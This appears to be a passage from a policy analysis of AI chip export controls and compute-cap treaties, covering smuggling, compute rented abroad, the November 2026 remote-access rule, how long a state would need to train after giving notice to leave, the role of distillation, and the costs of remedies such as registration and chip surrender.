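Customs records don't reliably show how many chips reached China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors trying to establish how many chips a state held before an agreement would face the same problem.

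### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rules barred exports of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the bar also applied to their overseas subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). But the rules did not expressly cover a Chinese company that rented time on somebody else's chips. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

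Data centres in Southeast Asia met the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel says Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributes much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

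The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that capacity rented abroad would provide 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

Most of this growth was not stockpiling, because companies rent capacity mainly to use it and demand was rising everywhere. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, with no binding cap in prospect. The export rules mainly changed where Chinese companies did their computing. An agreement that limits what its members may own could likewise push their firms to rent capacity in countries outside it.

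### The rush of November 2026

In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips. The Senate had not acted on it by November, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made new restrictions look more likely. On 12 November, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad, and that other companies had asked data centres about reserving it. Traders in China's grey market had begun to stockpile restricted chips. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 7.1% that day.

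This is weak evidence of a rush, because the unnamed sources described discussions and enquiries rather than signed contracts. But it fits the behaviour of Greek savers, who also reacted to political news.

BIS released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

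The rule gave companies little advantage for acting early. Data centres already providing this much access before publication had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Companies that had only reserved future capacity did not get this grace period. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, much like the exemption for goods in transit under the WTO's farm safeguard.

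Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by 27 November Zhipu had delayed new models because it had less access to chips, while data centres in the region had spare capacity. If both reports are right, the rush had failed to secure enough computing power. Rented chips make a weak reserve because the supplier's government can cut off access to them, but it can't easily recover a chip in a Chinese warehouse.

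A company might still stay below the threshold by dividing its work into small experiments at unconnected data centres. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 750 would need 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 53 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. Splitting a large training run between linked sites wouldn't avoid the rule, because BIS adds together sites that share resources or balance workloads, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

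### Chips held before notice, and building after it

The time a training run takes is

days = C / (N × r × 86,400)

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, r is the useful FLOP each chip performs per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a state wants to leave a compute cap and train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft. With r = 4 × 10¹⁴, 100,000 chips would take about 145 days and 200,000 would take about 72. The table shows how long after giving notice the state would finish the run if it waited until it was free to train.

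| Chips on the day of notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000, installed | Day 192 | Day 437 |
| 100,000, installed | Day 265 | Day 510 |
| None, but 100,000 installed 4 months later | Day 265 | Day 510 |
| None, but 100,000 installed 12 months later | Day 510 | Day 510 |

With 12 months' notice, building faster saves no time, because even a slow builder is ready by the time it is allowed to start. Having twice as many chips saves about 72 days whatever the notice period. With four months' notice, a fast builder can match a state that already had 100,000 chips, but only if it can buy its chips immediately. Other governments could refuse to sell to a state that had just announced it was leaving, and few states can make advanced chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

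The stock of chips matters even more if the state starts training before the notice period ends. A state with 200,000 chips that starts on the day it gives notice finishes on day 72, before either notice period ends. With 100,000 chips, it finishes on day 145, less than a month after a four-month notice period ends. A state with no chips can't finish before day 265, even if it builds quickly and ignores the notice period. North Korea needed little time after leaving the NPT because it already had the fuel rods. Notice gives the other members time to respond only if they know where the chips are and can check that nobody is training on them.

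A stockpile of chips is not especially expensive for a large company. At MIRI's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, less than half a percent of the $670 billion that American companies are spending this year. Power and buildings add to the cost, and the chips lose value as faster ones appear. But a company may not need a separate reserve, because many of the chips that run its existing models for customers could train a new one once the cap ended.

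### How much do Chinese developers depend on American ones?

An agreement could let the leading state loosen its limits when its lead over a rival fell below a certain number of months. Anthropic's promise to pause only while it is ahead works in a similar way. Such a trigger would be met sooner if the followers didn't slow down when the leader did.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, thinks Chinese developers would slow down considerably if they could not follow American ones. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American models now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind in that case. This builds on an estimate by IFP, which found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks Chinese developers recover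 half of it through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. ChinaTalk adds that a follower can also wait a few months and buy the same training data far more cheaply.

There is evidence that distillation works and that Chinese companies use it. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Because both models were DeepSeek's, the result doesn't measure dependence on American companies. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

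Others are more doubtful. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of earlier campaigns reported by Anthropic as "very mixed". Chan, in written testimony to Congress in April, stressed that Chinese companies concentrate on making models more efficient, partly because they lack chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a laboratory with few chips could overtake the leaders only through better algorithms and data, since copying mainly helps it catch up. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories will find such improvements faster, because their American rivals can run more experiments.

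American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If the dependence on distillation is strong, the gap should widen during 2027. Tom's Hardware already cites an estimate that the gap is up to nine months. But BIS restricted remote access at about the same time as companies tightened their defences, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

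A trigger may be met later if the follower slows down when the leader does. In an invented example, both advance at the same pace, and the leader is seven months ahead, measured at that pace. The leader then slows to half speed, but may drop its limits when its lead falls to three months. If the follower continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month, and the trigger is met after eight months. If the follower slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, the trigger is met after 16 months.

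There is no agreed way to measure the lead either. In autumn 2026, published estimates ranged from three to nine months, so a six-month trigger would already have been met according to some of them. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* separates two gaps that people often confuse: how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second matters more for security but has to be forecast.

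Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so a leader that wanted to escape its limits could make its lead look smaller by keeping its best models private for longer.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that governments should ask what the gap would be after a slowdown. That is the right question for deciding whether to slow down, but it makes a poor trigger because nobody can observe the answer beforehand. A political problem would remain even with a perfect measure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

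### Throttling trade to obtain a deal

If Chinese progress depends on American technology, the United States can use access to that technology as leverage in negotiations. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The paper recommends that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. Unlike a permanent ban, a throttle can be loosened if China agrees to terms.

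The threat works only if China wants what the United States would withhold. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claims that Beijing doesn't want the chips that President Trump agreed to sell it that December. The rush in November 2026 suggests that Chinese companies still want them, even if their government would rather they bought Chinese ones.

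Withholding chips might also speed up China's efforts to make its own by guaranteeing customers for Chinese manufacturers. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls this a legitimate debate. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. This suggests the danger is small for the next few years, though a protected home market could matter much more over a decade.

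China could also restrict exports in return. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average global share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

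The hardest problem with threatening to cut off chip supplies is timing. The threat has to be known to influence negotiations, but that gives Chinese companies reason to buy chips before it takes effect. If they already hold enough for a long training run, the cutoff will not stop that run. A surprise restriction avoids the stockpiling but gives up the chance to bargain first.

The United States has already used some of this leverage. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might be leaving remote access unregulated partly to keep that leverage for future use. BIS then restricted remote access without a deal on the pace of AI. But BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the United States could still offer access as part of an agreement.

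### Remedies and what they cost

Several measures could reduce the gains from acting early, but each has a cost and a gap.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Register all advanced chips | Reveals commercial secrets | Use of chips smuggled before registration |
| Limit how many chips a state may hold | Less computing for ordinary services | Training on chips meant for running models |
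| Set each state's allowance by its stock before talks began | Penalises lawful purchases | Even earlier buying before the next agreement |
| Loosen the cap in steps | A new dispute at each step | Preparation for the next step |
| Keep the threshold secret | Outsiders can't check the decision | Leaks and guesses |
| Surrender chips before leaving | Makes lawful exit almost pointless | Hidden chips |

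Registration has to come first, because limits, allowances and surrender all depend on knowing who has what. The November rule already requires monthly reports on the product, quantity, processing performance and destination of some shipments to five countries. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

Experience with arms control suggests that declarations need to be backed by inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Under the chemical convention, inspectors oversee the destruction of declared stocks and can visit a suspected site at short notice. The biological convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying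 the biological convention partly to protect companies' confidential information, and AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

A limit on chip stockpiles is hard to set because chips have lawful uses. A limit of 100,000 chips would still allow the 145-day run in the example above. A much lower limit would make AI services slower or more expensive, so inspectors would also have to monitor how the chips were used.

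An agreement can discourage a last-minute rush to buy chips by basing each member's allowance of unmonitored chips on what it held at an earlier date. For example, an agreement signed in 2028 could let members keep the chips they held on 1 January 2027 but require them to put later purchases in monitored facilities. A firm that bought 50,000 chips during the talks would then gain little. Without a register from that date, though, governments would have to rely on old invoices and would argue over how many chips each member had held.

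BIS has tried something similar by claiming that its 2023 rule had always prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies from abroad. The National Law Review mocks the claim as a surprise to companies that thought they were complying. Backdating can deter a rush, but it makes official advice less reliable, and once firms expect it, they may start buying at the first rumour of talks.

Loosening the cap in steps makes a large stockpile of chips less valuable. With the same illustrative chips, a 30-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 480,000, while one of 10²⁵ FLOP needs fewer than 10,000. If the first step allowed only the smaller run, a company would have less reason to hold hundreds of thousands of chips for a later step that might never come. But companies would lobby over each increase, and they could use a published timetable to decide when to build.

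A secret threshold would not stop preparation if firms still expected the limits to change. The SEC made a similar point when it refused to let money market funds keep redemption gates without a published threshold. Treaty members would also need to know the threshold to check that it had been reached, and several governments would struggle to keep it secret. A surprise date is more practical for one government acting alone. BIS applied its rule just three days after releasing it, but treaty members who must agree on a change can rarely move that fast.

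Of these remedies, only MIRI's requirement that states surrender chips before leaving removes the stockpile, but it does not work on hidden chips or on states that leave without notice.

None of the six remedies deals with copied weights. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of model weights, but BIS never enforced that control and abolished it in November 2026. Even if a government could track exports, it couldn't prove that nobody had kept another copy. Limits on chips would still make it hard for a departing state to train a much stronger model, but that state could run the models it had copied and improve them with comparatively little computing power.
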